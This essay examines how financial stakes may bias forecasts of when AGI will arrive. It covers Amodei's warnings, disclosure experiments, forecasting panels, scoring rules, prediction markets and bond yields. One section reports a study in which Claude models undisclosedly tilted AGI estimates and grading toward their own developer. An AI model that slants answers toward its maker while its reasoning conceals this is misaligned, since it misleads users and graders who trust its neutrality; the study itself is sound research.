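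The steps Anthropic took alone are therefore the better measure of cost. It promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The American Conservative reports that it is paying one of those evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, which is well under 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The delay is more expensive than it sounds, because more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. But outsiders can't tell whether the model would have been ready for pretraining on time anyway.

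Amodei's essay and Anthropic's prospectus for investors both imply that AI will soon be doing much of the work of improving AI, but they are less consistent about what to do. In the essay, Amodei wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". According to thezvi, the prospectus makes it the core of the business plan, and Anthropic claims there that it will lose to its rivals without it. A reader who cares only about the timeline can count the two documents as agreeing, but one who wants to know whether Anthropic will slow down has reason to worry.

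Amodei's warnings became more urgent as the offering approached, which at first sight counts against him. But the Hugging Face attack happened in July and METR reported on it in late August, so September was a natural time to write about it regardless of the offering. Altman supported the call for a slower pace, although OpenAI was no longer planning to list that year. Altman gave up little by this, since OpenAI had already indicated, according to Hindustan Times, that it probably wouldn't be ready. Readers also can't easily check whether Amodei's date had moved, because he was forecasting "powerful AI" in January and a particular kind of attack in September.

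Amodei's belief that AI is dangerous is much older than the share offering. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he founded Anthropic. He asked the Senate for a testing regime in 2023. He told Big Technology in *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that he was among the most bullish people about how fast AI would improve, and in June 2026 he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for it. His recommendation to slow down is more recent. He wrote in September that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how to control them. His critics use the same history against him, because he was already running a company that might benefit from regulation when he asked for it in 2023.

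He published the second part of the essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and asked for more than before, including a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Hot Air adds that under his proposal the government could block a company from training a model. If the essay had been a stunt to sell the shares, he could have dropped the subject once trading began. However, he had planned to keep nearly all of his shares, and regulation would be as useful to an incumbent after the listing as before it.

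The evidence counts strongly against the theory that Amodei made up a danger to sell shares, but much less against the theory that he believes in the danger and that his preferred remedy also suits his company. The second theory doesn't imply that he is lying, so it gives no reason to reject his timeline. His record of expecting things too soon is a reason for caution. The 6 to 12 months will end between March and September 2027, but he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of such an attack, which will be hard to disprove.

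### Testing only the forecasts one dislikes

A sceptic can accept Zuckerberg's remarks as a confession and dismiss Amodei's essay as marketing, while someone who expects AGI soon can call the essay brave and the remarks an excuse. Each can point to a real weakness in the statement they reject, since every statement here has one. As Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict, people who want a particular conclusion look harder for flaws in the evidence against it. The five questions can help them find those flaws.

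Questioning only the forecasts on one side can greatly distort a reader's conclusions, even if each question is a good one. Suppose a reader has ten sound forecasts of early AGI and ten equally sound forecasts of late AGI. Each question has a 20% chance of wrongly casting doubt on a sound forecast, independently of the others, and she rejects any forecast that fails even one. If she questions only the early forecasts, about three of the ten will survive. Left with three early forecasts and ten late ones, she will conclude that about three-quarters of credible forecasters expect AGI late.

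She can guard against this by having someone hide the dates before she answers the questions, or by asking whether she would have excused the same weakness in a forecast she liked. It also helps to give a forecast with a bad answer less weight instead of none. But the simplest method is to ask the same questions about all twenty forecasts. Only about three of the late ones would pass too, so she would again have an even split.

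## Disclosure and panels without a stake

Publishers can require forecasters to disclose their financial stakes or consult only people who have none, instead of correcting forecasts afterwards. Disclosure is easier, since nobody has to sell their shares or leave the panel. In the doctoral dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain argues that disclosure works only if listeners can judge how much the stake has influenced the advice and correct for it, and if the warning itself does no harm.

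### Coins in a jar

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) published the dissertation's first experiment under the same title. They divided 147 students into estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in six jars, and advisers, who wrote down a suggested value for each jar for an estimator to read. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers examined it closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

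Estimators could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers were paid the same way, but the others earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. Some of these conflicted advisers had to use a form that told the estimator, in large bold type under the suggestion, how the adviser was paid. All the advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy. Cain reports the averages, which can be compared with the true average value of $18.16.

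| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

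Advisers suggested about $3 more than they privately believed when the conflict was hidden, and about $7 more when it was disclosed. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00 and the estimators' average guess by $1.33, so the estimators discounted the advice but offset only about two-thirds of the extra exaggeration.

Students in the experiment generally undervalued the coins, so some exaggerated suggestions were closer to the truth than honest ones. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses missed by more because they were more scattered. Cain therefore also measured errors against what the unconflicted advisers thought the jars were worth, and disclosure still raised the average error, from $4.52 to $6.20. There were only about 20 advisers in each group, and the differences in earnings could be due to chance.

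Cain fixed some of these problems in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who disclosed their conflict suggested $255,000.

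Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after a disclosure. One is strategic, to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply, like the founder who says 20 years because investors will add ten to whatever he says. The other is "moral licensing", in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned.

Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Their answers still moved towards the suggestion, and the warning made no significant difference. Someone who hears "AGI by 2029, though he owns shares" may likewise settle on an earlier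 date than if they had heard no forecast.

### Later evidence on disclosure

Real advisers have reputations to protect, which might keep them honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added reputations to the coin-jar experiment. Clients chose between two jars they couldn't see, relying on an adviser's estimates of both. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client who picked them, and another 50 cents if the client then chose jar A. Clients rated their advisers from one to five stars, and later clients saw the average rating.

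The advisers systematically favoured jar A only when clients knew about the 50 cents, and the clients didn't fully allow for the bias. Deck and Tracy conclude that reputation controls conflicts of interest better than disclosure does. But their clients learned what their chosen jar was worth within minutes, and had a rough idea of what the other was worth. Someone who relies on an AGI forecast may wait decades to judge its accuracy, so we can't expect reputation to control forecasters' conflicts of interest as well.

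Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, or that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. If an AGI forecaster is sincere, a listener who looks for signs of lying won't find any and may stop discounting the forecast.

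Evidence from medicine is mixed too. Deck and Tracy cite a study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law was followed by fewer prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. In another study they cite, patients who learned about their doctors' financial ties were just as likely to trust them and keep their appointments. Disclosure may therefore change the behaviour of the people who must disclose more than it protects the people they advise.

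Nobody seems to have run these experiments with AGI forecasts. Disclosure would probably change little for a famous executive like Amodei, because his stake in Anthropic is already well known. Readers would learn more from disclosure by an engineer who posts a forecast online, a former employee who kept her shares, or a think-tank researcher whose next grant depends on the subject.

### What to disclose with an AGI forecast

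Many disclosures are too vague for a reader to use in adjusting a forecast. Cain quotes one in which the broker Charles Schwab warns that the firm, its employees or its clients "may have" positions in the companies it discusses. A useful disclosure for an AGI forecast would contain the following.

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Shares, salary and grants, as a share of the forecaster's wealth or income | $100,000 of shares matters more to a junior engineer than to a founder |
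| When the forecaster can sell | Someone selling next month gains from what buyers believe now |
| Which date would benefit the forecaster, and how | Stakes can favour late dates as well as early ones |
| The definition of AGI | Without it, a reader may mistake a different question for a bias |
| Access to unreleased models | A discount could throw away private information |
| Earlier forecasts, and when the stake began | A view that came before the shares can't be a result of them |
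| A forecast by people without a stake, on the same question | It gives the reader something to compare |

Some experimental evidence supports showing forecasts from people with a financial stake beside forecasts from people without one. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that people came closer to discounting biased advice sufficiently when they saw it beside unbiased advice. A report that gives an engineer's forecast of 2031 and discloses that most of her savings are in her employer's shares is more useful if it adds that people without shares, answering the same question, said 2041.

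Even full disclosure of a forecaster's financial interests can mislead readers about the direction of the bias. Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, put superintelligence about ten years away in 2024 and about two years away by mid-2026. Caruso (2026) reports in *Frontier Watch* that Son said he had made the 2024 estimate too long on purpose. A reader who knew only that Son invested in AI would have added years to that estimate, when the right correction was to subtract some.

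A full disclosure doesn't show how large the bias is, either. The reader learns that the engineer owns shares, but not whether owning them moved her AGI forecast by six months or ten years. So disclosure meets, at best, part of Cain's first condition.

A survey can avoid encouraging exaggeration by asking for the forecast first and the financial stake afterwards. Respondents who answer only once then can't shift their date to offset a discount they didn't expect. Members of a regular panel would soon learn to expect the discount, but they have less reason to exaggerate if the panel never publishes individual answers.

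### Counting again without the conflicted members

Panels can also use disclosures to check whether their result depends on the members who have a stake. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs, and some of those experts have had financial ties to drug companies. Anyone with a record of the votes and the ties can recount the votes without the members who had ties.

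Suppose a committee votes 9 to 4 for a drug, and two of the nine have worked for its maker. Without them the vote is 7 to 4, and a majority still favors the drug. If five of the nine had worked for the maker, the vote without them would be 4 to 4. The recount shows whether the decision depended on the votes of people who had worked for the maker. It doesn't show that they voted for the drug because of the money, since they may have known it better than anyone. Members with ties to a rival company need a separate recount, because they may gain if the drug fails. Removing both groups at once could hide two biases that cancelled each other out.

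An AGI panel can do the same with its median. Suppose four of its eleven members own shares in AI companies and forecast 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2033. The other seven forecast 2032, 2035, 2038, 2041, 2045, 2050 and 2060. The median of all eleven is 2035, and without the shareholders it is 2041. The six-year difference measures how much the panel's median depends on the shareholders but, like a gap between groups, doesn't show how much of the difference is due to incentive bias.

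The panel is so small that the change could also be due to chance. Removing four of the eleven members at random would move the median to 2041 about one time in ten. An analyst should therefore compare the recount with many random removals of the same size.

Recalculating the panel's median without the shareholders' answers is most useful when the median hardly moves. If it went from 2035 to 2036, people could still disagree about the shareholders' motives, but the disagreement would barely affect the panel's forecast. This doesn't hold if the members talked to each other before answering, because the shareholders may have persuaded the rest, and removing their answers wouldn't remove their influence.

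Something close to this check is already possible for forecasts about the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public, and reported each group's forecasts separately. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, so leaving out the AI company employees would not change the overall median. However, this forecast is about growth, and someone can expect AGI soon and still think the economy will take decades to absorb it.

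Employment is only a rough guide to who has a stake, so it would be better to recount forecasts by the forecasters' financial interests than by their job titles. The LEAP panel run by Murphy and colleagues would be a good place to try this.

To make that possible, a panel would have to record each member's employer, shares, options, consulting fees and grants, and update the record whenever members answer again. It would have to note who has seen unreleased models, so that an analyst could remove the shareholders without removing everyone who is well informed. Members could report their holdings in broad bands, such as "more than half of my savings", to protect their privacy, and the panel could publish the two medians without publishing anyone's holdings.

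The panel should also decide in advance what counts as a conflict. Almost anyone with a pension owns a little of Microsoft, Google or Nvidia, so excluding every shareholder would leave hardly anyone. If analysts could choose the threshold after seeing the answers, they could pick the one that gave the date they wanted.

### The Singularity Index

Other projects exclude company staff from the start. In July 2026 Caruso introduced the Singularity Index as an "incentive-isolated" estimate of how close the world is to superintelligence. Its score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the distance to superintelligence that AI has already covered.

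Experts score the most advanced AI systems independently, so that they don't copy each other. The headline number combines their scores for reasoning, the pace of progress, autonomy, AI's ability to improve itself, and computing infrastructure, with reasoning weighted most heavily. Experts also assess regulation and international competition, but these don't affect the headline number. The index gives the median and the spread, never an individual's answer, and Caruso promises not to publish a reading until at least ten qualified people have responded. The index changes only when a new round of answers is complete, so a company's announcement or funding round can't move it in between.

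Caruso acknowledges that in July the first full round was still being assembled, the pool of experts was small, and the public reading was preliminary. He considers the choice of experts the most serious problem, and concedes that independence from the companies "does not make the respondents right".

The index also differs from a timeline forecast in that a score of 0.6 doesn't indicate when the remaining 0.4 will be covered. If the score rose from 0.5 to 0.6 in a year, a reader could conclude that superintelligence was four years away only by assuming that every tenth of the distance takes equally long. The definition doesn't guarantee that, and there is no agreed test for superintelligence that would show when the score had reached 1.

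The eligibility rule for panelists is fairly loose. In *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment of frontier AI capability*, Q16 PBC, the company behind the index, recruited people for a first full cycle in October 2026 and asked that panelists not work at any of the companies they assess. The notice doesn't mention shares, so an investor or a former employee with millions of dollars in stock could apparently join. It also seeks people who are interested in AI safety and in what may happen once superintelligence arrives. Those volunteers may well expect superintelligence sooner than other experts do, and no employment rule would remove that selection effect.

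Caruso has a commercial interest too. The basic reading is free, but Q16 PBC sells a paid tier with the underlying analysis. He discloses this and argues that it gives him a reason to be accurate, not to favour a particular date. Unlike a weather forecast, the index can't be checked against events until superintelligence arrives, so his argument isn't convincing. A rising index is probably also easier to sell than a static one. His stake is tiny compared with a founder's, but "incentive-isolated" is too strong.

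### Who pays for independence

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions "be independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting", and that universities, charities, governments and international bodies should all house some of the work. Their main example of what can go wrong is FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced how well its new model, o3, had done.

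Outsiders had no easy way to rule out that OpenAI had used the solutions to raise o3's score, though Sarma and colleagues don't claim that it did. People use scores like this one to forecast AGI, so a forecaster with no shares could have moved her date earlier because of a test that an AI company had paid for. Excluding people with conflicts of interest from a panel doesn't prevent such conflicts from affecting the evidence the panel uses.

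The episode also shows how hard it is to say who is independent, because Sarma and colleagues themselves count Epoch AI among the organisations that already test models from outside the AI companies.

Funders outside the AI industry have interests of their own. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on the risks of advanced AI, gave a grant for Karger and colleagues' survey. Such a funder doesn't profit if investors expect AGI soon, but it has staked its reputation on the subject's importance, and the researchers it pays benefit if the subject seems urgent, as grant-holders usually do. Governments aren't neutral either, since a ministry can use an early AGI date to argue for a bigger AI budget.

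The results of that survey are somewhat reassuring, because its forecasts for economic growth were close to historical trends, and a funder looking for alarm is unlikely to have wanted that. But a funder can influence a field without changing any results, by deciding which questions get studied and which researchers have the money to keep studying them.

Every funder has an interest, so it makes more sense to look for funders whose interests differ. If a company, a charity worried about AI and a sceptical government department each paid for a survey, and all three surveys gave similar dates, no single funder's interest could explain the agreement. Three surveys with the same funder would be much weaker evidence, just as forecasts from ten executives with similar shares count for little more than a forecast from one. Funders can also limit their influence by committing the money several years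 in advance and letting the researchers publish whatever they find.

### Asking an AI

A language model used as a forecaster owns no shares and needs no grants, but its training could tilt its answers towards the AI company that made it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value Leakage* with a question about AGI. They gave models a tweet, made from Gary Marcus's writing, which argued that large language models will not lead to AGI. They then asked how likely it was that any company would reach AGI with such models.

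The researchers repeated the question many times, changing only the company tagged at the end of the tweet (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or DeepSeek). Because the question was about *any* company, the tag should have made no difference. They also asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, while mentioning a possible investment in one of the companies. In a third test, AI agents graded answers labelled as the work of different models, although a single model had written them all.

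| Developer of the model | AGI question, own developer named | Bubble question, own developer named | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Higher chance of AGI | Lower chance of bursting | Favoured answers labelled Claude over GPT |
| OpenAI (GPT) | No bias | No bias | Favoured answers labelled GPT over Claude in one of two sets |
| Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Slightly lower chance of AGI | Slightly higher chance of bursting | Not tested |

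In the AGI test, the bias towards Anthropic appeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Readers would have had trouble noticing it, because the models' written reasoning mostly didn't mention any conflict of interest. On the bubble question, Claude often did mention one, but rarely said that the conflict had affected its estimate. This is much like a person disclosing a financial stake without saying how it affected their forecast.

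Betley and colleagues can estimate what share of answers are biased, though they can't tell whether any single answer is. They take the median answer when the question names other companies, so half of those answers are above it. Suppose 60% of answers are above that median when the question names the model's own developer. Half would have been above it anyway, so the estimated share of biased answers is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 20%.

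This kind of bias is far easier to measure in models than in people. Researchers can change one word in a question to a model and compare hundreds of answers, but they can't ask the engineer who owns shares the same question again in a world where she doesn't own them.

The comparison between companies is less reliable. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so they expect the results to make Claude look worse than a neutral set of tests would. GPT models may have shown no bias on the AGI question because they have no preference for OpenAI, rather than because they are better at setting a preference aside. The grading test suggests that they aren't always neutral. Many of the biases were also small.

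The test also misses any constant bias. If training made a model too optimistic about AGI in general, its answers would be too high whichever company the tweet named. Models also learn from what people have written about AGI, including the executives' interviews, so the dates they predict may repeat the human biases that an analyst hoped to avoid. Leaving company names out of the question and averaging models from rival developers would help reduce favouritism towards one company, but not optimism that all the models share.

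These biases can reach readers who never ask a model for a forecast. Caruso drafted his post about the index with substantial help from Claude, then checked and revised it himself. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of RAND's review, which researchers directed, checked and revised. Using models from three rival companies makes a consistent tilt towards one of them less likely, but all three gain if readers expect AGI soon.

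## Payments for accuracy and the evidence of market prices

A founder who names an early date for AGI usually loses nothing if he is wrong. An organisation that wants his honest view could pay him based on how accurate his forecast is, so that exaggerating costs him money. Or it could ignore what people say and look at where investors put their money, since an investor who misjudges the date can lose a great deal.

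### The price of an honest answer

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster with no other stake does best by reporting her true probability. A common one is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score. If an engineer reports a probability *r* that AGI will arrive by 2035, then

*score = 1 − (r − outcome)²*

where the outcome is 1 if AGI arrives by then and 0 if it doesn't. A report of 70% scores 0.91 if AGI arrives and 0.51 if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is *p*, then

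*expected score = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²*

Her report affects only the last term, which costs her nothing when *r* equals *p*, so honesty pays best.

Now suppose an organiser pays her *k* dollars times her score, but she also gains *s* dollars per unit of reported probability, because investors hear her forecast and she owns shares. Raising her report a little brings in money at the rate *s* and loses it at the rate 2*k*(*r* − *p*). She does best where the two are equal:

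*s = 2k(r − p), which gives r = p + s/(2k)*

If each extra percentage point is worth $10,000 to her, *s* is $1 million for a full unit of probability (100 points), and keeping her exaggeration to one point takes a *k* of $50 million. If she believes 30%, saying 31% gains her $10,000 and costs her $5,000 in expected score. Saying 32% gains her $20,000 but also costs her $20,000, so she stops at 31%. The payment has to be this large because small exaggerations barely lower the score.

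The organiser needn't pay the whole $50 million, since subtracting a fixed amount from the payment doesn't change the engineer's best report. Anyone can earn $37.5 million by saying 50%. If the organiser subtracts that amount, the engineer can win at most $12.5 million, but if she said 100% and AGI didn't arrive, she would owe $37.5 million, which few engineers could pay.

The sums become impractically large for founders. If adding one percentage point to his forecast raised the share price by 0.1%, an Anthropic founder with $25 billion in shares would gain $25 million, and *k* would have to be $125 billion.

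A smaller payment can still help if the analyst knows the forecaster's stake. The exaggeration, *s*/(2*k*), is the same whatever the forecaster believes, so the analyst can subtract it unless the forecaster's report has reached 100%. The score then works like the penalties for lying in Kartik's model. But no payment for accuracy removes a bias that has already changed the forecaster's belief, *p*. In Mayraz's experiment, a larger bonus for accuracy didn't reduce wishful thinking.

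### Collecting after AGI

The engineer gains from her shares now, but payment for an AGI forecast may come many years later. If the organiser can't score her forecast for ten years and she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the $50 million has to be raised to about $74 million to have the same effect.

The money may also be worth less to her if AGI arrives. She might be dead, or so rich that another million dollars makes no difference. Suppose a dollar after AGI is worth only a fraction *v* of what it would be worth without AGI. Then, even with no outside stake, her best report is

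*r = vp / (vp + 1 − p)*

Payments meant to make a forecaster report honestly can lead her to understate the probability of AGI if she expects money to be worth less to her afterwards. Suppose she believes the probability is 50% and is paid under a scoring rule that would normally reward honest reports. If money is worth one fifth as much to her after AGI as it would be without it (*v* = 1/5), her best report is 17%. If money will be useless after AGI, her best report is zero whatever she believes, because she can only benefit from the payment if AGI hasn't arrived.

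Somebody also has to decide whether AGI has arrived. If a forecaster paid for accuracy thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI will come by 2035, but only a 50% chance that the judges would recognise it, she should report 20%. If her company could influence the judges, she should report a higher probability. Paying for forecasts of clearly defined events in the next year or two avoids most of these problems, but people who forecast those events accurately may not be accurate about AGI.

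### Scoring answers against other answers

Some payment methods don't require knowing the outcome. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. People earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. They also earn more for predicting the others' answers accurately.

Suppose 40% of a panel say that AGI will arrive by 2035, but the panelists predicted that only 25% would. The payment for an answer depends on the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. "Yes" earns log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and "no" earns log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own view as a clue to what others think. Someone who has seen good evidence for early AGI will expect others to have seen some too, and so expect "yes" to be more common than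 the average panelist predicts.

Peer prediction pays people according to how well their answers predict a colleague's. Suppose two engineers each see private test results. If the first sees fast progress, there is a 70% chance that the second will report fast progress. If the first sees slow progress, the chance is 40%. The organiser treats the first engineer's report as a forecast of 70% or 40% and gives it a quadratic score once her colleague has answered. If she saw fast progress, her expected score is 0.79 for reporting it and 0.70 for reporting slow progress.

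Neither method removes a bias that everyone has, because both reward people for reporting what they believe, and owning shares may already have changed those beliefs. Both can also fail to deter deliberate exaggeration. If the second engineer always says "fast" to please investors, the first earns 0.91 by saying "fast" and 0.64 by saying "slow", even if she saw slow progress. Under the truth serum, if 90% of a company's staff say "yes" and everyone predicted that 90% would, both answers earn zero, so there is no penalty for exaggerating.

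Pairing the engineer with a professor who owns no shares would remove her incentive to match an exaggerating colleague. But the professor hasn't seen the unreleased models, so evidence that only she has won't help her predict his answer, and the payment gives her no reason to reveal it.

### Bets and prediction markets

A public bet is a simpler way to put money behind a forecast. Someone who accepts an even bet that AGI will arrive by 2030 should think it more likely than not, unless they gain from the bet in some other way. A founder who privately gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by then and bets $1 million on it at even odds loses $600,000 on average, but that could be cheap advertising for a company raising billions. An engineer with most of her savings in AI shares might bet against AGI by then to insure herself against a crash, even if she doesn't doubt it will arrive.

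In a prediction market, many people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents roughly means that traders give the event a 30% chance. Sarma and colleagues say these markets reward accuracy and react to news faster than annual surveys do. Metaculus is not a prediction market, because its users don't buy and sell contracts. Its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and Sarma and colleagues report a similar trend on prediction markets. They also note that a platform has to define AGI narrowly enough to settle the question. A narrower target is easier to reach, which probably makes these dates earlier than those in surveys.

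The market price of a contract on AGI can stay wrong for years because correcting it ties up money. Suppose a contract pays a dollar in ten years if AGI has arrived by then, the platform pays no interest, and government bonds pay 4% a year. A trader who believes the chance of AGI is 30% sees the contract selling for 50 cents. She could bet against it for 50 cents and expect to get back 70 cents on average, but the same 50 cents in bonds would grow to 74 cents. On these assumptions, she has no reason to trade at any price between about 20 and 53 cents.

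Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies may try to move market prices to influence what others believe about AGI timelines, and that wealthy traders can do this most easily in long-range markets with little trading. If few people trade a contract on AGI arriving by a certain date, a founder could push its price from 30 to 50 cents without much opposition, and newspapers would then report even odds. A price from such a market therefore deserves little more trust than a forecast from a trader rich enough to set it.

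Two people who disagree about AGI can avoid the problem of worthless winnings if the sceptic pays first. Suppose he gives a believer $1,000 now, and she promises to pay him $2,000 in ten years unless AGI has arrived. At 4% interest, the $1,000 would grow to $1,480 by then, so she expects to gain if she thinks the chance of AGI is above 26%. She is in effect borrowing at a high interest rate because she doubts she will have to repay. If enough investors thought as she does, interest rates in general should rise.

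### What interest rates imply

In an essay first posted in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that AI powerful enough to transform the economy would bring either explosive growth or a risk of extinction, and that expecting either would raise interest rates. Long-term rates were low, so they concluded that investors either did not expect such AI soon or were making an enormous mistake.

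The argument uses a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

*real rate = impatience + σ × growth*

Impatience includes the chance of dying before spending one's savings, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. With σ at 1 and impatience at 1%, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the real rate from 3% to 31%. The actual American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%.

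The growth premise has some support from history. Chow and colleagues plotted real rates against later growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and found that higher rates tended to precede faster growth. But they ran no formal tests, their data start in 1985 at the earliest, and the periods overlap. None of those economies came anywhere near 30% growth.

Critics reply that growth can take forms that don't discourage saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. People might see little point in saving if AGI produced only more of today's goods, but they might save hard to afford AGI-developed treatments that slowed ageing.

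The gains from AGI may also go to a minority. Chow and colleagues answer that prices mostly reflect the wishes of the rich, who would then want to save less, and that 30% growth would have to benefit nearly everyone. The economist Caleb Maresca later reached the opposite result with a model whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his main calculations, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Even in a booming economy, investors could want safe bonds more than before if AGI might threaten their wages or savings.

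There is less evidence for the extinction premise. Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of interest rates and extinction risk, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, for instance, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. But Chow and colleagues acknowledge that people have a reason to save for a disaster that would ruin them without killing them. Investors who fear both ruin and extinction might not change their saving much.

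Even if both premises hold, low rates rule out less than they seem to. If investors think there is some chance that extinction or limitless abundance will make money useless by the time a bond pays out, they would pay proportionately less for the bond. The lower price raises the bond's yield, the annual return to a buyer. The table shows by how much, starting from a real yield of 1.6%.

| Chance that money is useless by the payment date | Added to the yield on a 10-year bond | Added to the yield on a 30-year bond |
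|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 7.3 points | 2.4 points |

The real yield on a 10-year bond was 1.6% at the end of 2022, which is hard to reconcile with investors giving such an upheaval a 50% chance within ten years. This fits the essay's claim that markets were decisively rejecting the shortest timelines. But a 20% chance within 30 years would add less than a percentage point to real yields, and an ageing population or a change in government borrowing could easily hide that. AGI that matched people at most work without causing either extreme might add even less.

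The last premise is that investors have thought about AGI and priced it sensibly. Chow and colleagues point out that anyone who knew the market was wrong could profit by betting that rates will rise. If the 30-year yield rose from 1.6% to 2.6%, a 30-year bond that pays only at maturity would lose about a quarter of its value. The bet could pay off before AGI arrived, as soon as other investors changed their minds, but that might take ten years, and the bettor could run out of money first. Markets can therefore be slow to correct an error about an event that has never happened.

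Bond yields are less likely than executives' forecasts to be skewed by self-interest, because the market for American government debt is far too large for a founder to manipulate and most of its traders gain nothing from making AGI seem close. Most of them haven't seen unreleased models, though, so low yields may show only that the public evidence hasn't persuaded them. The gap between executives' and traders' expectations persisted until at least March 2026, when Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

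### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it may be easier to learn from how rates change when there is news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at US government bonds around the release of major models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

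Bond yields fell around AI releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors had reacted as Chow and colleagues expected, yields would have risen when a release made AGI seem closer. To test whether the fall could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi measured the changes in yields around 5,000 sets of random dates, each matching the number of releases in each year. For the 15 trading days either side of a release, the p-value was 0.039 after adjusting for the many kinds of bond tested, meaning that chance alone would produce a change this large about 4% of the time. For 30 days either side, it was 0.132, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

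They then split the releases by whether the Metaculus median for AGI had moved earlier or later around the release date. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases that brought the median forward (p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows) and did not change significantly around the other 13. The result held when any single release was left out, but leaving out some combinations of two or three made it statistically insignificant. In the original version, Andrews and Farboodi had used only releases from 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around the 2025 releases that brought the median forward, but there were too few of these to support a firm conclusion.

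Investors therefore seem to respond to AI news, but it is hard to say what they concluded from it. In a simple model like the one behind Chow and colleagues' formula, the average release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points across all 30 releases. Alternatively, it would have lowered the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Either would be an odd conclusion to draw from news that AGI was closer. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and discuss alternatives. AI may enrich people who save most of what they gain, which pushes rates down, or it may make the government's debts look safer. However, the price of insurance against an American default barely moved, which is evidence against the debt explanation.

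The fall in yields also undermines the original argument from low rates. If good news about AI lowers yields, low yields aren't evidence that investors think AGI is far away. They may even partly result from investors expecting it.

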